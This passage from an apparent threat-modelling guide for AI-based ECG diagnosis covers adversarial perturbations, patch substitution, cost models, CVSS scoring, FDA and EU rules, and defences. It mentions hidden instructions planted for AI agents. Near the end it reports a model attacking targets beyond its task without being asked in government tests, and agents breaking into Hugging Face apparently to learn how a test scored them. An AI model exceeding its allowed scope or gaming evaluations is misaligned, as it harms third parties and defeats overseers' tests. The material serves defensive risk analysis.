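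Attackers can also target the model without using gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that a real attacker could make random changes, keep whichever works best and repeat. For this the attacker needs to see the model's outputs. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* surveyed 271 people who work with AI and found that outsiders could generally either query a model and see its outputs or do neither. All six kinds of attack in the survey were possible somewhere in practice, but researchers often assumed more queries than a real system would allow.

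An attacker who can submit inputs may still learn little from the results. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook filters spam through four layers. The first three check for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts, and suspicious activity, and only the last examines the content. A blocked spammer can't tell which layer caught them. Similarly, a clinic may not know whether its claim failed because of the classifier, a technician, a billing rule or a missing document. It may learn faster by trying another billing code than by adjusting a signal.

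Attacking diagnostic software may be easier than the alternatives when the software includes a language model, because a hidden instruction takes almost no effort to write. Pustozerova and colleagues report that attackers increasingly target AI agents, including by placing such instructions in the data the agents read.

### The case for a subtle change

Sending in someone else's scan would be simpler than an adversarial attack, but Finlayson and colleagues argue that it could be detected, because retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs are often as individual as fingerprints. Software could compare a new image with the same patient's earlier ones, and could search all earlier submissions for images that seem to come from one person. The second check would catch a clinic that used one sick patient's scan to support fifty claims. An adversarial perturbation would pass both checks because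 it leaves the patient's identifying features in place.

Finlayson and colleagues do not mention ECGs, but Chen and colleagues make the same argument about heartbeats, and it is probably the best reason for anyone to use a perturbation on an ECG. It also comes close to the example Gilmer and colleagues could not find, of an attacker who has to keep the changes small, because a clinic would have to do so to get past both an identity check and a careful human reviewer.

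The risk of being caught substituting another person's recording depends on whether anyone checks. A new patient has no earlier recording to compare, and a payer that receives only a diagnosis code has no recording at all. In the Taiwanese draft cases, the impostors' blood-pressure readings apparently gave nobody a reason to ask who had worn the monitor. An ECG trace carries much more information about the person it came from than blood-pressure readings do, but the hospital would still have to check it. Where nobody does, substitution remains easier and more reliable than a perturbation.

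In the *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, Finlayson also expected doctors to hesitate to send an insurer's software an obviously fraudulent image, partly for technical reasons but probably more for legal and moral ones. He thought many would be comfortable choosing the most favourable of several images, or rotating or rescaling one. A doctor who adjusts a real patient's image can think of it as presentation, which is harder when submitting a stranger's scan.

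This is plausible, and it fits the milder billing practices described earlier. But rotating a picture and choosing the best one are simple alternatives to the attack. Adding hidden noise calculated to reverse a diagnosis seems morally closer to using the stranger's scan, at least for a doctor who understands what the noise does. The argument would be stronger if a software company sold a tool that "optimised" images for approval, because the doctor would only have to click a button and might never ask how it worked.

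Some doctors who alter an input would not feel that they were cheating. *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning* (Slee, 2019) compares adversarial attacks with workarounds, in which someone changes an input to correct a system's mistake. A dermatologist who is sure that a mole is dangerous might alter a photograph that the insurer's software has wrongly classified as harmless. When the true diagnosis is uncertain, as it often is, nobody can tell the workaround from the attack by looking at the photograph. The comparison should therefore include an honest route, because a dermatologist who can easily appeal to a person has less reason to alter anything.

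Asked whether adversarial attacks were the biggest concern about AI in medicine, Finlayson answered, "Nowhere close!" He thought first of bias, overdiagnosis and the use of models on patients unlike those they were trained on. He and his colleagues wrote about attacks partly because senior people at hospitals and insurers, who were investing heavily in machine learning, generally hadn't heard of them. He said this in 2019, and nothing in the fraud cases since then contradicts it.

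### Expected gain

The simpler-route test is easier to apply consistently with a formula. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* states the principle that people attack only if the benefit exceeds the cost. Written out, the expected gain from one attempt is:

*E* = *p* × *G* − *C* − *q* × *F*

Here *p* is the chance of success, *G* is the gain, *C* is the cost of trying, *q* is the chance of getting caught and *F* is the penalty. A person who thinks this way picks the route with the highest *E*, and does nothing if *E* is negative for every route.

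Suppose a patient could get a $10,000 insurance payout for a false arrhythmia diagnosis but would lose $20,000 if caught. All the figures here are invented except the 42%, the rate reported for the 2026 signal-injection study.

| Route | *p* | *C* | *q* | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inject a signal | 0.42 | $500 | 0.05 | $4,200 − $500 − $1,000 = $2,700 |
| Put the patch on a relative with the arrhythmia | 0.90 | $200 | 0.10 | $9,000 − $200 − $2,000 = $6,800 |

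Injecting a signal is profitable on these figures, but substitution pays more than twice as much, even though it is riskier. If the service starts comparing heartbeats and catches half of all swaps, the chance of success falls to 0.45 and the chance of getting caught rises to at least 0.5. The patient then loses $5,700 or more on average by substituting, and injection becomes the best choice. These numbers illustrate Finlayson's argument, and they mean that a team should repeat the comparison whenever it blocks an easy method.

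A comparison of attacks should count the attacker's time and skill, which researchers often leave out. Apruzzese and colleagues looked at a 2021 contest to disguise phishing pages from seven detectors. The winning team of two used 320 queries and the third-placed entrant, working alone, used 608. But the solo entrant finished on day 12, while the winners submitted their last entry on day 42. Part of that time was tactical waiting, so the dates overstate the winners' work, but the query counts don't measure it at all.

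Some costs arise only once. The head of AI at the security company Sophos, whom Apruzzese and colleagues quote, said that the main expense is building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no obvious common mark, rather than calculating an adversarial example. If such a tool cost $50,000, a patient with one claim would not buy it, but a billing company could spread the price over 1,000 claims at $50 each. A perturbation therefore has the best chance of beating the simpler routes in routine fraud by a large organisation, provided that the payer checks recordings at all.

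The formula assumes that people know the true numbers, but they act on what they believe, so a patient who wrongly thinks that injecting a signal is easy may try it. The formula also leaves out people with no interest in money and software agents that no penalty can deter.

### Trying more than once

A success rate below half may not protect a service, because the attacker can try again. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of getting caught at least once grows in the same way. This table uses a 42.1% chance of success and an assumed 5% chance of getting caught on each attempt.

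| Attempts | At least one success | Caught at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.1% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 80.6% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 93.5% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 40.1% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few attempts. Going from three attempts to five adds about 13 percentage points to the chance of success and 8 to the chance of getting caught. With the invented payout and penalty above, a patient who had to fix the number of attempts in advance would do best to choose three, because a fourth adds $817 in expected payout and $857 in expected penalties, before counting any cost of the attempt itself.

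Someone who sees each result immediately can do better by stopping after the first success. On the same figures, this person would need 2.4 attempts on average and have about an 11% chance of getting caught along the way. A smartwatch gives immediate results, but a patch gives none until the report arrives, and each new patch requires a new prescription and perhaps an explanation.

All of this assumes that attempts are independent, which is doubtful. An attempt may fail because the signal doesn't suit the person's heartbeat or because the service's filter removes it, and the next attempt will then probably fail for the same reason. At the extreme, an average of 42.1% could mean that the attack always works on 42.1% of people and never on the rest, so five attempts would be no better than one. If the signal instead works 80% of the time on half of people and 4.2% of the time on the other half,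 the average is still 42.1%, but the chance of at least one success is only 56% in three attempts and 60% in five. To find out which case applies, researchers would have to report results for each person over repeated attempts.

Attempts can also become more likely to succeed as an attacker learns from failures and adjusts the signal. The risk of getting caught may rise too, since a technician who dismisses one odd recording as noise might look more closely at a third from the same patient.

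Repetition can work against the attacker as well. If a doctor orders a second recording to confirm a surprising result, the chance that the attack succeeds both times is 42.1% × 42.1%, or about 18%. With a third recording it is about 7%. These figures also assume that the attempts are independent. The second assessment in the Taiwanese draft cases was not independent of the first, because an impostor could wear the monitor again.

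## Ranking the threats by severity and ease

Comparing each attack with simpler ways to get the same result removes some threats from the list but doesn't rank the rest. The team ranks those by rating how badly a successful attack could hurt someone and how easy it would be to carry out. Medical device makers already do this for ordinary security flaws. Their methods suit software that either has a flaw or doesn't, so they need some adjusting for a classifier, which is sometimes wrong even when nobody attacks it.

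### How bad the result could be

The FDA's 2016 guidance, *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, has a five-level scale of harm that a clinic can use. The levels are negligible (inconvenience), minor (a temporary injury that needs no treatment), serious (an injury that needs professional treatment), critical (a permanent or life-threatening injury) and catastrophic (death). Falsely detecting a few premature beats would usually be negligible or minor. Missing atrial fibrillation could be critical because the patient may have a stroke. A false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation can be serious if a healthy person takes anticoagulants and bleeds, although a patient who faked the diagnosis is unlikely to take them.

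The scale covers injuries to patients but not financial losses. *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's guidance for companies seeking to market a device, treats business and reputational risks as outside the agency's assessment of safety and effectiveness. A payer that covers telemetry when the doctor ordered a cheaper service loses money, but the patient may be unharmed. A hospital or payer should therefore record financial loss separately from injury. Combining them in one score would require the team to put a dollar value on injuries such as strokes.

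The ranking also needs a separate entry for the number of people affected. A wearer who swaps a patch changes one report, while someone who lowers the supplier's alarm threshold changes every customer's reports.

### Why device makers rate exploitability

For accidental faults, engineers follow ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, which combines the severity of a harm with its probability. For example, a manufacturer can estimate how often a battery will fail by testing 10,000 of them and counting the failures. The FDA argues that this doesn't work for security, because nobody can calculate the likelihood of a deliberate failure from past data or a model. It recommends a separate security assessment that rates exploitability, meaning how easily someone could use a weakness, given the access, skill and equipment needed.

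Suppose a service audits 10,000 recordings and finds no forgeries. By a common statistical rule, the true rate is below 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, if the audit catches every forgery. If it catches only one in ten, the limit rises to 3 in 1,000, and a service with 100,000 patients a year could have up to 300 forgeries. Nobody knows how many forgeries an audit misses. Even a good estimate would cover only past recordings, and the rate could rise if someone published an easy attack tool.

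Rating exploitability avoids invented probabilities, but it leaves out whether anyone wants to carry out the attack. It also makes security risks hard to compare with ordinary errors. A team that knows its software misses 3 arrhythmias per 1,000 patients can't compare that rate with a "medium" exploitability rating to decide where to spend the next $100,000.

The FDA's argument is stronger for some threats than for others. False billing codes have a long history, and a payer with audit data could estimate how common they are, but there is no such record for adversarial attacks on ECG classifiers. The FDA itself makes some use of history, since it wants manufacturers to design out any flaw in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog, a list of weaknesses that attackers have already used.

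Before a device goes on sale, the FDA lets a manufacturer either assume the worst case or justify a lower rating that will hold for the device's lifetime. A lower rating is hard to justify because the agency expects exploitability to rise with time. If a penetration tester (someone hired to attack the system) gets in today, a real attacker will probably find it easier in five years.

### When ease and gain disagree

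Exploitability measures whether someone could carry out an attack, while expected gain, discussed in the previous section, measures whether a particular person would want to. One can be high when the other is low.

| Threat | Exploitability | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| A relative with an arrhythmia wears the patient's patch | High, since it takes no technical skill | High if a payout or exemption depends on the report |
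| An intruder on the hospital network takes over a bedside monitor like the CMS8000 | High, since it takes no login | Low for anyone who wants a particular diagnosis |
| A drug company pays the supplier to lower the alarm threshold | Low for an outsider, who needs the supplier's help | High, since every extra diagnosis could mean a prescription |
| Someone delays physicians' feedback to hide one ventricular beat | Low, since it takes full knowledge of the system and access to its messages | Low |

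Low expected gain is a poor reason to rank an easy, potentially fatal attack lower. Ransomware gangs don't care whose monitor stops working, and the AI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal had nothing to gain.

The bribed supplier shows that exploitability depends on the attacker. An engineer at the company may be able to change the threshold in minutes, so a rating of "low" is correct only for outsiders. The team should rate each threat for the best-placed person with a reason to attempt it, and write that person's name or role beside the rating.

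The team can then sort threats into a few broad bands by severity and exploitability, and order them within each band by expected gain. A threat with documented cases, such as substitution, should rank above a similar one that has worked only in a laboratory.

Some teams score severity and ease from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. A catastrophic attack that is almost impossible (5 × 1) then gets the same score as a trivial one that anybody could manage (1 × 5). The scores are only rankings, so a severity of 4 doesn't mean twice as much harm as a severity of 2. A grid with severity on one axis and ease on the other keeps the two ratings separate.

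### The MITRE playbook

In 2021, the non-profit research organisation MITRE and the Medical Device Innovation Consortium published the *Playbook for Threat Modeling Medical Devices*. The FDA describes it as an educational resource that covers several techniques and uses fictional devices as examples. Its four central questions are what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the team did a good job. The playbook leaves the choice of rating scale to the team.

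STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining powers the attacker shouldn't have). A team draws the path the data takes and goes through the checklist at each point.

A patient might have a relative wear the patch. This is spoofing at the electrode, because the service attributes the relative's heartbeat to the patient. The team would probably rate it as easy, with minor physical harm and a financial loss as large as the benefit claimed. The checklist works well here if the team's diagram starts at the skin, since a diagram that starts at the device would leave out the person wearing it.

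STRIDE works less well for the conscripts who drank coffee and went without sleep, because nobody impersonated them or tampered with the monitor. A clinic that records a patient repeatedly until the software makes a mistake also falls outside STRIDE's six threat categories, since every recording is genuine and the software runs as its developers intended. A team can cover such cases by also asking, at the classifier, who would benefit if the label were wrong.

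### Attack trees

The security researcher Bruce Schneier popularised attack trees in 1999. An attack tree has the attacker's goal at the top and the different ways to reach it as branches below. The team adds up the costs of the steps in each branch, and the cost of the goal is that of the cheapest branch. In this example, the goal is a report of atrial fibrillation for someone with a healthy heart, and all the costs are invented.

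| Branch | Steps, all of which the attacker needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Find someone with atrial fibrillation ($200); move the patch ($0) | $200 |
| Signal injection | Build the equipment ($400); calculate the signal ($100) | $500 |
| A bribe | Pay a technician to confirm a false finding ($3,000) | $3,000 |
| Editing the stored file | Hire an intruder ($5,000); forge a convincing trace ($1,000) | $6,000 |

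The attacker's cheapest route to the goal is substitution, at $200. Making signal injection impossible would not change that cost, so injection should rank below substitution, however alarming an injection demonstration looks. Stopping substitution would raise the cost to $500, and stopping both would raise it to $3,000. The tree therefore ranks threats by how much removing each one would raise the attacker's cost, and the order changes as the cheaper branches are removed.

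When the target is a classifier, the least reliable cost estimate is the one for the step "calculate the signal". Picking a lock costs about the same each time, but a perturbation made for one model often fails on another, as Jia and Liao found. A team can't estimate this cost reliably unless it has tested its own classifier, and retraining the model may change the estimate. The $500 estimate also depends on injection being able to produce a convincing run of atrial fibrillation on a real patient, which the volunteer experiment didn't test.

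### CVSS and its medical rubric

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a software flaw from 0 to 10. CISA's 9.8 for the worst flaw in the Contec monitor is a CVSS score. In version 3.1, the part of the score for ease of attack is:

Exploitability = 8.22 × *V* × *C* × *P* × *U*

*V* depends on where the attacker has to be, from 0.85 for anywhere on the network to 0.2 for physical contact with the device. *C* is 0.77 for a simple attack and 0.44 for a complex one. *P* is 0.85 if the attacker needs no account, and *U* is 0.85 if no one else has to do anything. The formula then adds a score for impact, which is 3.60 if the attack makes the data completely untrustworthy but doesn't expose private data or stop the device. It rounds the total up to one decimal place.

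| Threat to a patch service | Exploitability | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inject a signal at the patch | 0.52 | 3.60 | 4.2 |
| Put the patch on another person | 0.91 | 3.60 | 4.6 |
| Alter recordings on the server over the internet, without a login | 3.89 | 3.60 | 7.5 |

The scores for injection and substitution are almost the same, although injection requires electronics and knowledge of the model, while substitution requires a willing relative. Both scores are low mainly because the attacker has to touch the device. This is an obstacle for a stranger, but the wearer has the patch for two weeks. If the team treated access as no obstacle for the wearer and used 0.85 for *V*, substitution would score 7.5, the same as breaking into the server remotely.

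MITRE also wrote a *Rubric for Applying CVSS to Medical Devices*, which the FDA accepted as a development tool in 2020. The rubric keeps the CVSS formula and adds questions that help a team choose the input values, such as whether an attacker could alter data that doctors use for diagnosis or treatment. An attacker who injects a signal at the patch could do so, which supports the full impact score of 3.60.

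CVSS also lets a hospital adjust an attack's score for its own circumstances. If treatment depends on the software's reading alone, the hospital can rate accuracy as highly important, which raises the injection score from 4.2 to 6.0. If a physician rereads every trace, the hospital can rate accuracy as less important, which lowers the score to 2.4.

CVSS scores describe flaws that a manufacturer can find and patch, but a classifier's tendency to misread altered signals is a matter of degree. The formula has only two values for attack complexity, so an attack that works 3 times in 40 gets the same rating as one that works 42% of the time. False alarms and missed illnesses also get the same impact score, because both make the data wrong. CVSS is more useful for the computers around the classifier than for the classifier itself. FIRST, which maintains CVSS, warns that a score measures severity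 and shouldn't be treated as a measure of risk.

Newer guidance may fit better. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* points manufacturers to AAMI CR515:2025, which gives detailed advice on threat modelling for medical devices that use machine learning.

### What the FDA asks for

The FDA issued the current version of its premarket guidance on 3 February 2026, replacing one from June 2025. According to RAPS's *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance*, some of the revisions were made to match the agency's new rules on manufacturers' quality systems, which had just taken effect. Companies may follow the guidance or take another approach that meets the law.

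Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act is binding. It applies to any "cyber device", meaning one that has software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to attack. The manufacturer must give the FDA its plans for dealing with flaws after sale, set up processes that keep the device secure, and list its software components. The guidance also covers devices with no network connection, such as an ECG patch that the wearer mails back.

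The FDA recommends that manufacturers write down the assumptions behind a threat model, and that the model cover the whole system around the device, including hospital networks and update servers, from manufacture to disposal. The agency's example of an assumption is that hospital networks are hostile, so an attacker can alter, drop and replay any message. Contec apparently relied on hospitals to set up their networks as its manual instructed, which this assumption would have ruled out. The assumption also makes the attack on physicians' feedback easier than the table above suggests, because anyone who can replay messages can probably delay them.

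The FDA also asks how the manufacturer scored each risk before and after reducing it, and what level of risk it accepts, but doesn't prescribe a scoring method. The agency wants to trace each threat from the threat model through the risk assessment to the test that addressed it. A manufacturer could include a cheating wearer under "reasonably foreseeable misuse", one of the factors the agency lists, but the example of a hostile network will probably lead most companies to think of intruders first.

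For AI, there is a separate draft, the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations* lists the seven AI risks that the draft wants manufacturers of cyber devices to address:

- data poisoning
- model inversion or stealing, in which an attacker works out private details of the model or copies it
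- model evasion
- data leakage
- overfitting, in which a model learns its training data too closely and does badly on new patients
- model bias
- performance drift, in which accuracy changes over time

Overfitting, bias and drift can happen without an attacker, but Hogan Lovells reads the list as covering people who exploit or cause them. Model theft should rank higher than its direct harm suggests, because a thief can use the copy to calculate attacks with full knowledge of the model. The list omits substitution, such as submitting a relative's heartbeat, because a classifier that reads it correctly has not malfunctioned. It also does not name prompt injection, although a manufacturer could treat it as a form of evasion. A company that ranked only these seven threats would leave out some of the easiest attacks on an ECG service.

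The FDA had not finalized the draft by July 2026, when its website still marked the document "Not for implementation". The agency's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* had put the final version on its B-list, a lower priority than the A-list. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on 2 October that AI guidance, possibly this document, is among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027.

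### What the EU asks for

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. The FDA's equivalent is still a draft.

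Most diagnostic ECG software would count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, because EU medical device law requires an outside body to assess it. Article 15 of the Act requires security measures that suit the circumstances and the risks. It doesn't prescribe a way to rank threats, but a provider can hardly show that its measures are suitable without some kind of ranking.

The article requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who try to change a system's outputs. That phrase fits an intruder better than a patient who is supposed to wear the patch or a clinic that is entitled to submit recordings. The passage on adversarial examples doesn't say who the attacker is, so a cautious provider would count patients and clinics as possible attackers.

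*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law moved these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. A provider that waits until 2028 to rank its threats will do so long after it has finished designing its product.

### Why the number of papers is a poor guide

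Loss of service has much better evidence of harm than evasion, but ranking threats by the number of papers in Chang and colleagues' survey would put evasion (43.8% of the studies) far above loss of service (8.2%).

Chang and colleagues' 8.2% covers only attacks on the availability of the AI itself, such as poisoning that makes a model useless or inputs that make it run slowly. Research on ordinary ransomware is mostly published elsewhere. The figure is good evidence that AI security researchers pay little attention to lost service, but not that nobody studies it.

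For ECGs and similar recordings, the survey lists five evasion studies and one poisoning study. The difference is probably due to convenience, because a researcher can download thousands of public heartbeats and attack a classifier on one computer, while testing whether hospital staff would notice a swapped patch requires a hospital's cooperation. The field is also small, with roughly 10 to 20 papers a year, so a few groups can change the percentages.

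For software that predicts disease risk (2% of the studies), the survey lists two papers on evasion and none on poisoning, so the team should rate its exploitability as unknown rather than low. Chang and colleagues suggest filling such gaps with evidence from similar systems. For example, an attack that works on software that classifies medical images will probably also work on software that locates a tumour in them. They call this a hypothesis that needs to be tested by experiment, so the team should mark any rating borrowed this way as provisional.

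An absence of papers can also mean that an attack is difficult. The survey found none on AI for surgical guidance or surgical robots. Chang and colleagues point out that such systems may be hard for researchers or attackers to reach, and that an attacker might make little profit compared with the cost. The lack of papers therefore doesn't show that these systems are safe, because researchers may just not have access to them.

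### When to rank again

A ranking goes out of date when the service around the software changes, even if the software doesn't. Removing a human reader is the clearest example. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper describes risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm an incorrect output could do. The agency is also considering whether software for patients carries more risk than software for professionals, because patients may be less able to judge an output.

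The paper is only a request for comments and isn't about ECG classifiers, but its two axes, severity and ease, apply to them too. If a service replaced its technicians with software, as Johnson and colleagues propose, a forged normal reading would rank higher. The ranking would also depend on whether the software runs on a smartwatch or reports to a cardiologist.

Human review can also lapse gradually. Suppose technicians overrule 5% of the software's findings in January and 0.2% in December. The software may have improved, or the technicians may have started clicking "confirm" without looking. The team should find out which before it relies on their review in the next ranking.

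The expected gain from forging an ECG also rises when an insurer starts requiring the automated report with each claim. The manufacturer may not hear about the change, since the insurer has no duty to report it. Billing staff will probably notice first, when a new box appears on a claim form, so someone on the team should check with them regularly. A hospital should also rank the threats again if it starts ordering its waiting list by the software's output.

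Attack skill is also becoming easier to obtain. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) describes the UK AI Security Institute's tests of an early version of OpenAI's model. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software the target gets from someone else. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, the model completed such an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of simulated runs, without being asked to. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%.

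Simulated targets may be easier than real ones, and OpenAI says the public version refuses advanced requests of this kind. But AI agents have also broken into real systems. METR (August 2026), which evaluates AI models, investigated a July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part. The break-in gives manufacturers that build classifiers on downloaded models a reason to review how they rank poisoning through a supplier, even though the agents seem to have been trying to learn how a test scored them.

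This evidence raises the exploitability of break-ins at servers, networks and suppliers, which used to require rare skills or the money to hire someone who had them. It has much less bearing on signal injection. An AI system could probably write the code to calculate a signal, since the methods and heartbeat data are public, but the patient would still have to build the equipment, attach it and get the trace past a technician. Easier break-ins could also make the high success rates of attacks on stored ECG files more relevant, because an intruder who can edit files has the access those experiments assumed. The same intruder could often change the name on a recording or the text of the report instead, so these simpler attacks should move up the list as well.

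## Choosing defences that fit the ranked threats

Once the team has ranked the threats, it matches each one to a defence. Most defences stop only one kind of person at one point on the path, so a team that starts with the most sophisticated defence may fail to address its top threat. For each threat, the team should look for the cheapest measure that would stop the person best placed to carry it out.

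| Defence | Whom it stops | What gets past it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash or signature at capture | Anyone who edits a recording later | Signal injection, substitution, a patch on a camera lens | Managing keys and keeping the raw files |
| Independent analysis | A clinic, insurer or supplier that would shade the result | A wearer who cheats at home | A fee for each reading |
| Identity check | An impostor who wears the patch | Injection, or small changes to the patient's own trace | False alarms about honest patients |
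| Duplicate check | A clinic that reuses one patient's trace | A trace used only once | A searchable store of recordings |
| Human review | Anyone whose changes leave the true rhythm readable | Substitution, good forgeries, borderline cases, false normals that nobody opens | Staff time |
| Limits on access and queries | Outsiders who practise on the real classifier | Transfer attacks, insiders | Less information for honest doctors |
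| Robust training | Anyone who relies on small perturbations | Any genuine recording | Ordinary accuracy and computing time |
| Tamper detection from the signal | Someone who splices in another person's heartbeat | A recording that is entirely someone else's | False alarms |
| Outlier checks on claims | A clinic that upcodes routinely | A single false claim | Auditors' time |

### Hashing and signing at capture

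A provenance check is a technical proof that a recording came from a given device and that nobody has changed it since. Finlayson and colleagues suggested in 2018 that imaging devices immediately store a hash of every image. A hash is a short string that software calculates from a file. Changing a single voltage in an ECG file changes its hash, so an investigator can recalculate the hash from the file the classifier received and compare it with the stored one.

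The stored hash has to be out of the attacker's reach, because anyone who edits a file can also calculate a new hash for it. A hospital's ECG machine can send each hash to a separate server. A mailed patch is harder to protect, since the wearer holds both the recording and the hash for two weeks. The patch could instead sign the hash with a secret key in its chip, so that anyone could verify the signature but making one would require the key. An intruder who takes over a device can still make it sign false data, so signatures would not have helped a hospital with a hijacked CMS8000 monitor.

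A hash also can't detect tampering that happened before capture, such as an injected signal or, as Finlayson and colleagues concede, a computed patch on a camera lens.

Filtering or compressing a recording changes its hash, so the service would have to hash and keep the raw signal. Finlayson and colleagues also noted that American medical record systems had no shared way to authenticate a file, and thought that verifying images at every stage would be extremely costly. Hashing once at capture is much less work, and it protects against intruders who can edit files on a server, the group that gains most from easier break-ins.

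In *ECGGuard*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) embed patient details in the ECG signal as a watermark that software can read later. They trained the system to avoid changes that would alter an arrhythmia classifier's predictions. It recovered more than 98% of the bits even after the recording had shifted by 10 to 50 samples, while older methods did no better than guessing. If errors were independent, 98% accuracy per bit would leave a 64-bit message intact only 27% of the time, so the system also uses error-correcting codes. A watermark that survives processing helps show whose recording it is, but it is poor evidence that nobody has altered the recording.

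### Analysis by someone with no stake

Finlayson and colleagues also suggested sending raw images to a third party for analysis, so that neither provider nor payer could manipulate them. They compared this to the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), the US federal rules on how laboratories handle and analyse patients' samples. In a 2019 *Science* article, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues proposed extending CLIA itself to cover precautions against adversarial attacks.

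Independent analysis is a suitable defence against people who control the software or the files. An insurer couldn't quietly raise the threshold for a positive result if someone else ran the classifier. In the *Science* article's hypothetical case, a drug company adds noise to the scans taken after treatment. It couldn't do so if the scanner sent each scan directly to an outside reader.

The outside reader must be independent, though, and the California radiology group described earlier allegedly was not. A firm that gets most of its income from one insurer also has a reason to please that insurer.

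Rereading every recording would be expensive, but rereading a random sample works well against anyone who cheats often. If an outside reader checks a random 5% of a clinic's recordings and the clinic forges 20 a year, the chance of sampling at least one forgery that year is 64%. For a patient who cheats once, the chance is 5%.

### Checking whose heartbeat it is

Substitution was the cheapest route in the attack tree, and the direct defence is to compare the recording with an earlier one from the same patient. *Detection of Tampering in Wireless Electrocardiogram Using Hybrid Machine Learning* (Deshpande, Getnet and Dargie, 2025) reviews several systems that identify people by their heartbeats. One, which also used motion sensors, was over 98% accurate on 34 people doing seven activities. Another had an equal error rate of 7.62%, meaning it can be set to reject 7.62% of genuine users while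 accepting 7.62% of impostors.

At that setting, a service with 100,000 honest patients a year would wrongly flag about 7,600 of them, so a mismatch should lead to a supervised second recording rather than an accusation.

The earlier recording must also come from the right person. In the Taiwanese draft cases, an impostor wore the monitor for both assessments, so the two recordings would have matched. A clinic could use the first few minutes after a nurse fits the patch as the reference and require the rest of the recording to match it. This costs almost nothing, but a service that mails patches to people's homes can't do it.

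A duplicate check searches past submissions for the same heartbeat under different names. An insurer can normally search only its own files, so the check would miss a clinic that submitted one sick patient's trace once to each insurer.

Identity checks make subtler attacks more attractive, as the expected-gain example showed and Finlayson and colleagues predict in the *Science* article. A team that adds an identity check should therefore re-rank signal injection and file editing.

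### What a human reader catches

A physician who reads the trace is a strong defence against small perturbations, which rarely changed the specialists' diagnoses in Han and colleagues' experiment. The physician's skill does not help when someone submits a relative's trace as their own, because the arrhythmia is genuine and the correct reading is the one the cheat wants.

Review fails for a different reason in borderline cases, such as the dermatologist's doubtful moles. A reviewer who disagrees with any one result cannot prove it wrong.

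The pattern may still show up in the totals. Suppose that about half of borderline cases normally come out positive, and that one clinic reports 45 positives out of 60. The chance of 45 or more is about 1 in 15,000. The clinic might just treat sicker patients, so the result is a reason to check its original files rather than proof of fraud.

Human review protects only the recordings that someone opens. If a service sends physicians only the episodes its software flags, it should also send them a random share of the recordings in which the software found nothing. Checking 2% of them would probably miss a single forged normal reading, but 500 such checks should reveal a sensitivity lowered enough to hide an arrhythmia in one of every 100 recordings.

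Language models make review harder because they also explain their answers. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports that manipulated models suggested ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers. The models could also write plausible reasons for wrong conclusions, and non-experts would struggle to spot the errors. A reviewer should therefore look at the original trace or note before reading the model's account of it.

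### Limits on access and queries

An attacker who can test altered signals on the real classifier can keep adjusting them until one works. The winners of the phishing contest described earlier used 320 queries. The same number of attempts on iRhythm's service would cost £84,800, at £265 a patch. On a smartwatch that takes 30-second ECGs, they would take 2 hours and 40 minutes and cost nothing.

A patch service therefore hardly needs a query limit. A limit is worth having on services that let people upload recordings and get an immediate answer. These services can also withhold exact probabilities, which an attacker could use to tell whether a change is helping. But a doctor may use the probabilities to decide which findings to doubt, and a cap on smartwatch recordings could stop someone with real symptoms from taking one.

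Query limits do little against a transfer attack, which an attacker can prepare on public data. They also don't stop insiders, so a hospital that runs its own classifier should use ordinary access control to restrict who can read the model's parameters. This withholds the knowledge that Ono and colleagues' attack relied on.

### Training the classifier to resist

Adversarial training, the most common way to make a classifier robust, puts altered examples into its training data. For each recording *x* with correct label *y*, the training software searches for the small change δ that does the most damage, then adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce that damage:

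min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of *L*(*f*θ(*x* + δ), *y*) ]

*L* measures how wrong the model's answer is. The search for δ may take 20 steps per recording, each needing about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training can take many times longer.

Jia and Liao trained an ECG network on examples of attacks. Before this training, it withstood only 4.1% of attacks that used faint noise. Training on faint noise also protected it against their forged heart attacks, 90.2% of which it then resisted. After training only on the forgeries, it withstood just 2.98% of faint-noise attacks. A network trained on one kind of attack may therefore remain vulnerable to another.

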